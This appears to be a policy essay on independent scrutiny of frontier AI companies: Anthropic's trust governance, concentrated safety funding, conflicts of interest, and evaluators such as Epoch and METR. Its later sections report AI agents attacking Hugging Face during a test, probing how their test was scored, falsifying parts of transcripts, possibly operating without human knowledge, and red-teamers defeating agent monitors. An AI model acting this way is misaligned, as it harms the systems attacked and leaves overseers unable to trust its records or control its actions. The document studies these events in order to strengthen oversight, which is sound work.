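One proposal is to give the trust full-time staff, including a few people who can interpret a model's test results. They would need the right to see internal evaluations and to interview employees in private. This would make up for the trustees' lack of technical knowledge and let them notice a problem without waiting for a frightened researcher to contact them. Ten people costing $1 million each would cost less than an hour and a half of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The company should pay for several years in advance, because it could otherwise cut the budget of people investigating it. The staff should also agree not to take jobs at Anthropic for some time after leaving the trust.

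Another proposal is for the chief executive to promise publicly that he will not resist removal. He could still argue his case to the trustees and the board, but he would not organise the staff against them or take his team to a competitor. The promise would be easy to make while relations were good, and employees would remember it if he broke it.

The promise would also be easiest to break when it mattered most. A chief executive who believed that the trustees were about to hand the future to a more reckless company would feel justified in fighting them, and Anthropic has already withdrawn one promise because of what its competitors were doing. The founders could make this one harder to abandon by writing it into the rules of Founder LLC. The rules could deny a founder any say over the Class F vote in a dispute about their own dismissal, and stop the founders from asking employees to overrule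 the trust until, say, 60 days after the trustees had published their reasons. The delay would give employees time to read the evidence before taking sides.

Anthropic could also fix several smaller weaknesses with little effort or expense. It could publish the full trust agreement, if it has not done so, and state plainly what majority of founders and employees can overrule the trustees. It could bar the chief executive from breaking a tie about his own job. The trustees could promise to fill any empty seat within 60 days and keep a short list of people who have already agreed to serve.

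## Dependence on a few funders

Anthropic's trustees would find it easier to act on a warning if people outside the company had already investigated it. Most of the outside groups that could do this are nonprofits, and Coefficient Giving gives AI safety nonprofits far more money than any other funder. Nearly all of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Anthropic's stock market listing may soon produce donors on the same scale, but their fortunes will come from a company that many of these nonprofits study or criticise.

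### How much of the money comes from Coefficient

Nobody keeps an official total of AI safety funding, so estimates of Coefficient Giving's share depend on what the estimator counts. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours made the best-known estimate in his post *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* (January 2025). Coefficient Giving described its own position in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, listed eleven funders in August 2026. The percentages given below for the bulletin come from adding up its figures.

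| Source and date | Coefficient's share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, January 2025 | Over 50% | Philanthropic money for AI safety |
| Coefficient, October 2025 | "A concentrated share" | The same, with no percentage |
| Bulletin, for 2025 | About 72% | $400 million of roughly $550 million |
| Bulletin, for 2026 | About 56% | An expected $1 billion of roughly $1.8 billion |

The 72% is probably too high, because the bulletin leaves out some donors, such as the Astralis Foundation. As a rough check, Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists gave $9–15 billion to climate work in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That puts AI safety at $450–750 million. If the figure was at the top of that range and grew by half in 2025, Coefficient's $400 million would be only about 36% of the total. But the $400 million covers only grants that Coefficient has made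 public.

The figure for 2026 is also uncertain. It matches *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post in which a Coefficient staff member expected Good Ventures to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year. But according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, later said it would give away $2 billion in total, about half of it to global health charities. If AI safety took the other half, Coefficient's remaining causes would get almost nothing. If AI safety received $700 million instead, Coefficient's share would be 47%.

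Around half is therefore a reasonable estimate of Coefficient's share for 2026, and the share was probably higher in 2025. These figures leave out what governments and AI companies spend on safety research, so Coefficient's share of all spending on AI safety is much smaller. But they also leave out some of its influence over other donors. In October 2025 it was advising more than 20 other large donors on AI safety, and by May 2026 its staff said there were dozens, some with billions to give. A nonprofit funded by one of these donors may have received the money because of Coefficient's advice.

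### How a funder shapes a field without giving orders

Coefficient's influence shows most clearly in what it has not funded. Coefficient Giving says Good Ventures sometimes turns down grants that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding, such as grants to conservative groups working on AI policy. It also admits that it was slow to see the growing value of technical safety research. A smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already paying for some of this research, but researchers it turned down had few other funders to approach. Todd adds that Good Ventures, as a foundation, cannot legally pay for political campaigns. He also says it funds little research on agent foundations, a mathematical theory of goal-seeking systems popularised by MIRI.

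Some of these decisions may be right, since every funder has to reject most ideas and a foundation can't be blamed for obeying the law. But a rejection by a funder this large can end a line of work. If there were ten funders of equal size, the applicants could apply to another.

Coefficient also increasingly decides which groups come into existence. According to the May 2026 post, Coefficient's staff look for a gap in the field, recruit a founder to fill it and help the new organisation start. They closed an open call for proposals to make time for this. The founders of such a group owe their jobs to the funder from the start, and may never have had to persuade anyone else that the idea was good. Still, the staff's wish list included a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised auditors, which an AI company would be very unlikely to have chosen.

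Many of Good Ventures' main grantees are trying to reduce their dependence on it by taking only a minority of their money from any one source. This gives smaller donors unusual influence. If a group will accept no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each extra dollar from another donor lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. A group that can't attract other donors has to either depend on Good Ventures or stop growing.

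There is much less evidence about what applicants leave out of their proposals. One adviser to large donors recalls strategy meetings in which people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. Any sensible charity asks this about its main donor, and the anecdote doesn't show that anyone dropped a good idea because of the answer. Finding out would require comparing what groups wanted to do with what they proposed, but the groups have an obvious reason not to share earlier drafts.

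The claim that researchers adopt Coefficient's opinions because they expect rewards is mostly conjecture. It is plausible, since people who hope for a grant read what the funder publishes and talk to past recipients. But interpretability became popular even though few grants were earmarked for it. The pattern of grants would be the same whether the prospect of money changed researchers' opinions or Coefficient funded people who already agreed with it.

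### Coefficient's ties to Anthropic

Karnofsky, Coefficient's co-founder, now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. He no longer decides on Coefficient's grants, and Berger has led the organisation since 2023. But people who worked with Karnofsky for years may now have to judge groups that want to stop Anthropic from building its next model.

Moskovitz and Tuna have reportedly given away his early stake in Anthropic, a substantial sacrifice given what the shares are now worth, so they no longer stand to profit from it personally. Whoever received the shares took on the conflict of interest, at least until they sell. The gift also doesn't remove conflicts of interest that come from friendships.

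Coefficient has dealt with such ties partly by disclosing them. When it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed on the public grant page that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. This let readers judge the grant with the relationship in mind. The usual further step is recusal, in which anyone with a tie to the applicant stays out of the decision.

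Both rules suit a grant to a single organisation better than they suit this field. Anthropic can have an interest in a grant decision even when it isn't the applicant. It would lose from a successful campaign to pause AI development, and might gain from research that makes its models easier to control. A grantmaker with friends at Anthropic could follow every rule about applications from Anthropic and still favour its view of the problem in many other decisions. Coefficient could reduce this risk by having grantmakers with no close ties to any AI company assess proposals that would restrict those companies, and by asking them to record their reasons for rejecting a proposal.

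Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Berger has rejected the general charge, telling Semafor, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Neither statement settles the matter, because a funder could decline to support PauseAI to protect Anthropic, or because it thinks a pause would fail or the group would campaign badly. Since its reasons are private, outsiders can't rule out the first motive, and Coefficient can't easily disprove it.

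### What Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged

The founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity is only part of what may follow the listing. Anthropic has also set up a Public Benefit Fund, and it matches shares that its staff pledge to charity. About half the staff take part in the matching programme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays TechCrunch's estimates of what the fund, the staff pledges and the match could be worth:

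| Source | What it would give | Rough value |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | 80% of their equity | $112 billion at the $83 listing price |
| Staff | Shares pledged to causes they choose | $23 billion |
| Anthropic's match | Three times the pledge of longer-serving staff; an equal amount for newer staff | $53 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | About 850 million shares, or 5% of the company | $80 billion at about $95 a share |

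These are promises and estimates, and very little of the money has reached a charity. Dagens PS' *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* notes that the founders can withdraw their pledges. It also reports that the shares had fallen below $83 by the Tuesday after the listing, so the pledges were already worth less than the table suggests.

The Public Benefit Fund also differs from an independent foundation. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* describes it as a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so a charity seeking money from the fund would depend on Anthropic. The fund may support nonprofits or pay people directly, such as those who lose work to AI, but it may not use its shares for lobbying or political contributions. Anthropic would add another 2% of its shares for each 50% rise in its valuation, if its board agrees.

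Staff can sell their shares only in stages. They could sell 10% on the day of the listing and can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many must wait 60 days after making a plan before they can sell, twice the legal minimum. The founders could not sell any shares on the first day. Gifts of shares are also restricted, so for at least several months nonprofits will know that a great deal of money may be coming but not who will get it.

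Groups may be most tempted to keep quiet during those months, when they are still hoping for a grant and have to please donors they may never have met. Transformer reports an EA Forum user's warning that AI company insiders will tend to favour charities that suit their own interests, and that groups which take their money could look like a lobby for Anthropic's shareholders. It suggests that PauseAI and MIRI are unlikely to get much, while groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible could do very well.

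This is a forecast, and nobody has yet shown that a group softened its criticism in the hope of a gift. But the incentives are real. On the figures in the table, the founders will keep about $28 billion between them, or $4 billion each, after giving away what they have pledged. Each would still lose a great deal of money if a charity persuaded governments to stop Anthropic from releasing new models.

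One encouraging precedent is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and also pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. His stated priorities for grants include speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches. His example shows that a person can own part of an AI company and still pay people to restrain it. But Tallinn had worried about AI for many years before he invested and already had a fortune from Skype, so he may not be a good guide to how a young engineer whose whole fortune is in one stock would act.

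Anthropic's money could also make funding for scrutiny less reliable. TNW notes that Coefficient's $36.6 million grant to Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, while the next influx of money will come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. If AI companies' share prices collapse, the budget for checking their work will shrink, perhaps just as the companies are cutting their own safety teams to save money.

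### Whether many donors think differently

The best reply to these fears is that Anthropic's wealth is spread across many people. About 600 employees held shares worth more than $100 million at the listing price, and up to 2,800 held more than $10 million, according to 24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026), which cites a firm that tracks private-company shares. Any one of the 600 could fund a small nonprofit alone. As individuals, they can also do things Good Ventures can't, such as giving to political campaigns, and they don't need a committee's approval to fund an idea that looks odd.

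How much variety these donors would add depends on how similar their judgements are. Under the formula used earlier for opinions about AI risk, 600 donors whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 with one another are worth only roughly three independent judges. That is still better than one, and the correlation may be lower on subjects such as animal welfare or the moral status of AI systems.

The correlation between the donors' judgments is probably much higher on whether Anthropic should slow down. They have all chosen to work there, and most hold its shares and have friends on its staff. At a correlation of 0.9, the 600 donors are equivalent to about 1.1 independent judges. An influx of Anthropic donors could therefore narrow the range of opinion about Anthropic within AI safety, while making the field more varied in most other respects.

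These donors could reduce the variety further by choosing the same adviser. People who work long hours at an AI company have little time to study charities, and Coefficient offers to help anyone who gives at least $250,000 a year. Coefficient is experienced and would probably choose better than a busy engineer. But if 600 donors follow one adviser's list, that adviser's judgement decides where all their money goes.

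### Two funders of the same size

One proposal for reducing the dependence is to build a second funder as large as Coefficient instead of doubling Coefficient's size. The argument is that two organisations can disagree, so an applicant whom one misjudges can go to the other.

Suppose Coefficient funds 60% of good projects and 10% of harmful ones. If a second funder had the same rates but judged projects independently, the share of good projects funded by at least one of them would rise to 84%. The share of harmful projects funded would also rise, to 19%, which is another example of the unilateralist's curse. Now suppose the second funder makes the same decision as Coefficient three times out of four, because its staff trained there and know the same people, and judges independently the rest of the time. The shares would then be 66% and 12%, so the second funder would add few harmful projects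 but also fund few of the good ones that Coefficient missed.

A second funder that closely resembled the first would still give applicants another chance when a tired grantmaker misread a proposal, and would let a group survive a quarrel with one programme officer. It would not help much if both funders shared a mistaken belief, and it would offer no protection from a fall in AI shares if both held them. A critic of Anthropic would also gain little if the two funders' staff had the same friends.

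A new foundation is also most likely to end up as a copy of Coefficient, because experienced grantmakers are scarce. Coefficient's staff say that one new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and that hiring rounds routinely end with fewer people than planned. A new foundation in a hurry might hire from Coefficient, which would leave the field with two understaffed funders that share the same opinions. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* claimed that the recent graduates described in the post as successful hires had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. If that is right, funders could search much more widely for candidates.

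Two large funders besides Coefficient are already growing. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises rich donors, will direct $350 million to AI safety in 2026, nearly six times its 2025 total. It expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. The foundation's wealth comes from a different company than that of Anthropic's donors, which is useful because neither has a reason to spare the other's company. But both would lose from rules that slowed the whole industry, so campaigners who want such rules still need donors with no large stake in either company.

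A second funder would therefore add the most if its founders paid for it from diversified wealth, hired people who had never worked at Coefficient, and gave it a board without close ties to AI companies. Inexperienced grantmakers will waste more money at first, but that seems worth accepting given how much Coefficient says it missed in technical safety.

### Regranting, long grants and refusing the money

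Regranting is a cheaper way to bring in more people's judgement. A donor gives several people a budget each and lets them choose the grants. On Manifund, a public platform that works this way, 234 grants in 2025 totalled about $6 million, an average of roughly $26,000. Coefficient's 226 published grants averaged almost $1.8 million. Regranting is therefore much better suited to paying a researcher's salary for six months than to funding an organisation with 50 staff.

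The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which works on a larger scale, asks temporary panels to recommend grants. In 2025 they chose 89 organisations, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. A commenter who has sat on these panels challenged Coefficient's claim that it lacks the staff to spend its money well. He named five groups that could each use another $10 million and asked why Coefficient can't choose sensible grants if part-time panels can do so in a month or two. He argued that the panels should stop if the work is too hard for them.

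The recruitment post's author answered that some groups were deliberately limiting Coefficient's share, and that others fell below its standard or were waiting for someone to review them. In some cases, he said, Coefficient also had private information that made it doubt a group the panels had supported. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient share this information with the panels. Sharing it would prevent some bad grants, but funders who share their views on every applicant will also agree more often. A reasonable compromise is for funders to share facts, such as evidence of fraud, but keep their opinions about whose research is promising to themselves until each has decided.

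Regranting also leaves the original donor in control of the total. The regrantors at FTX's Future Fund all lost their budgets when FTX failed. Lightcone Commons, a new programme announced by Oliver Habryka, starts from a better position because its first money comes from several donors, including Tallinn and Moskovitz. It expects to give about $20 million in 2026, which is only 2% of what Coefficient's staff expected to give.

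Long, unrestricted grants reduce a group's fear of losing its next payment. A group with a five-year grant can publish an unwelcome finding in its first year and have four years to find another donor if the first one takes offence. The donor cannot stop paying if the work turns out badly, so these grants suit groups with a good record better than new ones. The protection weakens as the renewal date approaches, unless the donor decides on renewal two years early.

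Anthropic's donors could go further and endow a few critics. A group that spends $5 million a year would need an endowment of about $100 million if it drew 5% annually, which is less than 0.1% of the founders' pledge. The founders would have to give the money in a single transfer, keep no seat on the board, and let the group sell any Anthropic shares immediately so that it did not profit from the company's success. Gratitude might still make the group's staff gentler than they ought to be, but they would not have to worry about losing a future gift.

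Other groups will prefer to refuse money from AI companies. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, accepts no donations from companies that develop frontier AI or, at present, from their employees. Some evaluators have similar rules. Refusing such money is the simplest way for journalists and auditors to protect their credibility, and their work is worth little if readers suspect them of favouring a funder. A group that studies a technical problem and seldom judges any company may lose good research for a small gain in credibility if it does the same.

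Groups that turn down Anthropic's money also make fundraising harder for everyone else, because they have to compete for the rest. If they also want to limit Coefficient's share, they will use up donations that smaller groups need. Refusal is also hard to carry out, because some Anthropic employees are likely to put their shares into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity and pay it out later on the donor's recommendation, and others may give through Coefficient or Longview. A group that wants to avoid Anthropic's wealth entirely will need to ask its other funders where their money came from, and those funders will need records that show this.

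## Outside evaluators and their ties to the companies they test

An outside evaluator can refuse an AI company's money, but it still needs access to the company's models, records and staff, and the company can set conditions on that access. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures how fast AI is improving, produced a set of test questions for OpenAI without telling many of the question writers that the questions were for OpenAI. METR, another nonprofit, takes no payment from the companies it tests, but it lets them decide which of their secrets it may publish.

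### OpenAI's commission for FrontierMath

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. This benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, consists of hard, unpublished maths problems that Epoch paid mathematicians to write. The problems have to stay secret, because a model that had trained on the answers could score well without being good at maths. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them. Earlier models had solved about 2%.

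Around the time of that announcement, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the work. A LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then complained that nobody had actively told the mathematicians. To prevent leaks, Epoch had asked them to sign nondisclosure agreements and avoid email and online editing tools. The post's author believed that most of them expected Epoch alone to run the test and keep the answers private.

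Epoch AI stated in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the solutions to most of them. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, which it requested before the November launch and received only shortly before the o3 announcement.

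The contract explains why the public did not know, but it doesn't excuse Epoch for not telling the mathematicians. Epoch acknowledged that it had always been free to tell them an AI company was paying. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said it should have pushed harder for openness, especially towards the people who wrote the problems.

Epoch had two safeguards against cheating. One was a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems, which outsiders could not check. The other was a "holdout" of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would never receive. But bruce, an EA Forum user, pointed out that the holdout did not yet exist when Epoch first mentioned it, and Epoch's January statement said that it was still finalising the set.

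A holdout of fifty problems can also reveal only a large unfair advantage. If a model can really solve 25% of new problems, its score on the holdout has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50), or about 6 percentage points, so it will usually fall between 13% and 37%. Epoch would notice if a model had memorised hundreds of answers, because it would score far better on the other problems than on the holdout, but an unfair advantage of five points would be too small to distinguish from chance. A company that knows what sort of problem a test contains can also train its model on similar ones, which would raise the model's score on the holdout too.

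OpenAI could study the test and its competitors could not, so comparing their models on it was unfair even if everyone kept their word, though none of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Many people who read about o3's score in December did not know that OpenAI had this access.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose sponsors publicly. It also accepted another commission from OpenAI for harder problems. Under a stricter rule, a company could pay for a benchmark, but Epoch would not give it the problems until Epoch had stopped using them. Epoch may now be able to insist on this because it has other money. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists more than $34 million since March 2025 from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, including $22.7 million in October 2026. This funding makes Epoch less dependent on AI companies but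 more dependent on Coefficient Giving.

### What METR accepts, and what it may publish

METR gets its money from foundations, individuals, pooled funds and the UK's AI Security Institute, which all give donations, and from a small contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from an AI company and can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. This rule will matter more as Anthropic's staff begin to give away their shares. METR doesn't seem to need their money, since its *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

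METR does accept free use of the companies' models, for everyday engineering as well as for tests. This is a weaker tie than cash because METR can't pay salaries with it, but its researchers would notice if the free use stopped. METR could afford to buy much of what it uses. The credits it spent on its largest investigation of 2026 were worth about $400,000, or less than 1% of those new commitments. But it can't buy access to unreleased models, and a company can withdraw that access at any time.

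Ties of career and friendship are harder to end. Barnes, METR's founder and a former OpenAI employee, has written that OpenAI would not let her give away her shares, so in 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of them, which leaves her with a financial interest in the rest. Paul Christiano, whose research centre launched METR, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

METR also recruits from the same small group of people as the companies. Barnes explains that it has to employ staff who might otherwise work at a frontier lab, because the safety arguments it checks depend on details of how the labs train their models. A METR researcher who writes a harsh report may therefore be criticising a future employer. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in the relevant report. Disclosure works for past jobs and current shares, but not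 for a job that a researcher might want in two years. METR could ask staff not to join a company within a year of assessing it, though this would make recruitment harder.

METR's right to publish has grown. It has said that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit, partly because nondisclosure agreements covered all of it and METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found. In 2026 METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the report, but METR says they had no editorial control. Their approval power evidently did not stop METR from publishing an unwelcome conclusion. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start operating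 without human knowledge.

A May 2026 review of Anthropic is even better evidence of METR's independence. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had assessed the danger from AI that automates AI research, and METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used its model, which METR thought revealed little about the overall risk because of the sample size and the way the questions were framed. Anthropic still let METR review two sections of its next Risk Report, in October and November, and METR also published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the company.

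Anthropic gains something from this treatment, since an evaluator's approval is worth more if it sometimes says no. But no release depended on the May review, and a finding that delayed a profitable model might strain the relationship more.

Readers also have to trust METR about things they can't see. METR (2026) sorts both technical secrets and information about its relationships with labs into six levels of confidentiality. When it reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, METR (2026) received the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's redactions. The May review was narrower. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to only summarise internal evidence on which its report relied heavily.

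After an earlier review in 2025, METR warned that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the process. Even an honest evaluator can reach the wrong conclusion if the company chooses what the evaluator sees.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. A week later, on 28 July, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. The next day, METR agreed terms with OpenAI for investigating the attack.

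METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of its access to OpenAI in unusual detail. OpenAI admitted three people to its premises: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working for METR on contract. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, which brought the total to six. OpenAI did not pay for the work but supplied $400,000 of credits.

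The terms fell well short of METR's own proposal, which The Decoder summarised:

| What METR said a thorough investigation needs | What the three investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete records of what the agents did | About 285 transcripts at first, and about 1,300 by the third visit, many with small gaps |
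| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None: the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the unreleased model either, because it had locked the model away after the incident. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside the company could check how the model behaved in a slightly different situation.

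The investigators agreed to answer seven questions about what the agents did and why. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own inquiry and planned repairs. By OpenAI's own account, agents compromised more of its internal systems after 13 July, so the investigation did not cover some of the events that reflected worst on the company's controls.

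OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except for the general terms of the engagement. The investigators' private report had more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the published version, and the investigators paraphrased others. The investigators said they had disclosed in the report any other removals by OpenAI that were important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the draft's emphasis and tone in response to more general comments from OpenAI.

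In a footnote, the investigators admitted that concern about future incidents had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, because a report that was too painful for OpenAI might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They stood by their conclusions. An evaluator whose access depends on goodwill has a reason to be gentle even when nobody asks it to be, and METR deserves credit for acknowledging this in print.

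They were equally open about what they could not verify:

- They had to take OpenAI's word that nothing important had happened between 26 June and 6 July, when it wiped an earlier set of the agents' messages.
- They found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. They saw no sign that agents had also managed to edit or delete messages or logs afterwards, but could not rule it out.
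- They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out and had not checked its claims.
- They had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. The investigators found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

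Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have reduced the last problem, though OpenAI might not have wanted to show its transcripts to a competitor.

The public still learned a good deal from the two reports. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI's own account ran to 37 pages and the outside one to 91. The outside investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, whereas the press had generally assumed they were trying to steal the answers. OpenAI left the exact instructions it had given the agents out of its report and did not answer Forlini's question about them.

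METR called the exercise an excellent precedent, and as a first step it was, because OpenAI let outsiders read its agents' private reasoning within weeks of an embarrassing failure and gave them more data when they complained. But the inquiry was less independent than the investigators' pay and conclusions. OpenAI decided which days they could examine, supplied the records and had final say over what non-public information they could publish. If it does the same after a worse incident, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the agreed dates covered the most damaging evidence.

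### Evaluators who stay

Dario Amodei proposed a closer arrangement in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026. As a first step, AI companies would accept embedded outside evaluators. The other steps, coordination across the industry and between countries, depend on other people, but Anthropic committed to the first on its own. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment.

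The work METR has listed since then looks more like longer visits than permanent posts. In October a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found several new weaknesses. But a METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, six months before the essay, so this kind of access can't be credited to the pledges. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports also continue a practice that began in 2025.

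A pledge of this kind leaves most of the important terms open. A company that invites an evaluator voluntarily can choose a friendly one and end the arrangement when it likes, unless it signs a contract that gives up those rights. An evaluator who can lose her place at the company for writing an unwelcome memo has much the same problem as an employee, but without an employee's shares or legal protection.

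The argument for embedding evaluators in a company is that they learn things visitors can't. In 2023, OpenAI's directors got most of their information from the chief executive and two of his deputies. Someone who worked in the building every day could notice that a test had been postponed or that a safety team had stopped getting answers. The objection is that an embedded evaluator would also eat lunch with the people she was assessing, come to see their deadlines as reasonable, and perhaps hope to join them.

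Suppose, using invented numbers, that a visiting evaluator notices 30% of serious problems and reports 90% of those, so the public learns of 27%. An embedded evaluator notices 80% but reports only 60% of those because of friendship and fear of dismissal, so the public learns of 48%. On these figures, embedding is better unless the embedded evaluator reports fewer than about a third of the problems she notices.

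But an embedded evaluator's silence could mislead outsiders, as could the silence of former employees bound by exit agreements. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a company has a serious problem, and believe that she would report 90% of what she noticed. If she says nothing, they will lower their estimate to about 22%. She actually reports less often than they believe, so they should lower it only to 34%. A company could therefore gain a better reputation from an embedded evaluator than her work justified, without asking her to hide anything.

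Contracts could reduce this danger. The evaluators' employer, not the company being tested, should choose which evaluators work there and when to replace them. The employer could move them between companies every year or so, before they became too attached to one. A company that ends the arrangement early should have to announce this within days and give its reasons. Evaluators also need advance permission to report an urgent danger to a named government official, since a company about to make a bad decision is unlikely to grant it then.

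Companies can reasonably set some conditions for security, such as restrictions on copying files. METR had two security incidents in 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with a permanent place inside several AI companies would be a very attractive target. Companies can restrict copying without controlling what the evaluator concludes.

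### Audits that a company must buy

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Its law, SB 315, requires every large frontier developer to have an independent audit each year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have otherwise similar laws but require no such audit. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, says those two states ask large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors.

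The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including by publishing and following a safety framework, and whether its internal controls are adequate to keep it compliant. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise. The company must hand over everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, as Wilson Sonsini points out. METR's investigators, by contrast, could only ask OpenAI for such material.

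The law also requires checks for conflicts of interest and sets rules for publishing the results. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the company must keep each unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so an investigator could later compare it with the public version.

AI companies hire their own auditors, so an auditor that wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient, as accountants do with the businesses whose books they check. Two proposals would give officials some influence over who does this work. A California bill introduced in 2025, AB 1405, proposed a public register where AI auditors would enrol and people could report them for misconduct. The register would make bad auditors easier to identify, but it wouldn't by itself require any company to be audited. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would go further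 by having the government license and oversee auditors, though developers would still choose which licensed auditor to hire.

The arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI, by commissioning Epoch | Epoch writes the test, but OpenAI owns it | Epoch may publish any model's score; it needed permission to name its sponsor |
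| METR's Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | METR's donors; companies give free use of models | METR and the four companies, by agreement | Internal models and some non-public information | Companies approve non-public evidence but can't edit |
| The review of OpenAI's July incident | METR's donors; OpenAI gives credits | OpenAI, by invitation | Records that OpenAI supplies, for dates it sets | OpenAI may remove non-public information |
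| Embedded evaluators, pledged in September 2026 | Depends on the contract | The company, unless it gives up the choice | Potentially the closest of all | Depends on the contract |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The company | The company, within rules on conflicts and competence | Everything reasonably necessary, by law | The law sets rules for publication |

Illinois gives auditors the firmest right to information, but only to check whether a company followed its safety framework. They don't have to decide whether the framework, which the company writes itself, is any good. If Anthropic had been subject to such an audit in early 2026, it could have dropped its promise to pause and then passed an audit against the weaker policy. In its May review, METR examined the more useful question of whether Anthropic's evidence supported its claim about the danger, but no law obliged Anthropic to allow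 this.

Amodei has argued that the state laws don't go far enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that makes the other three worse. According to The Decoder, a government agency could block a model or withdraw it from use, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Anthropic had also supported SB 315. His plan would supply the power that voluntary evaluators lack, but a large company can afford compulsory tests more easily than a new competitor can, and Anthropic will probably have views on what the tests contain.

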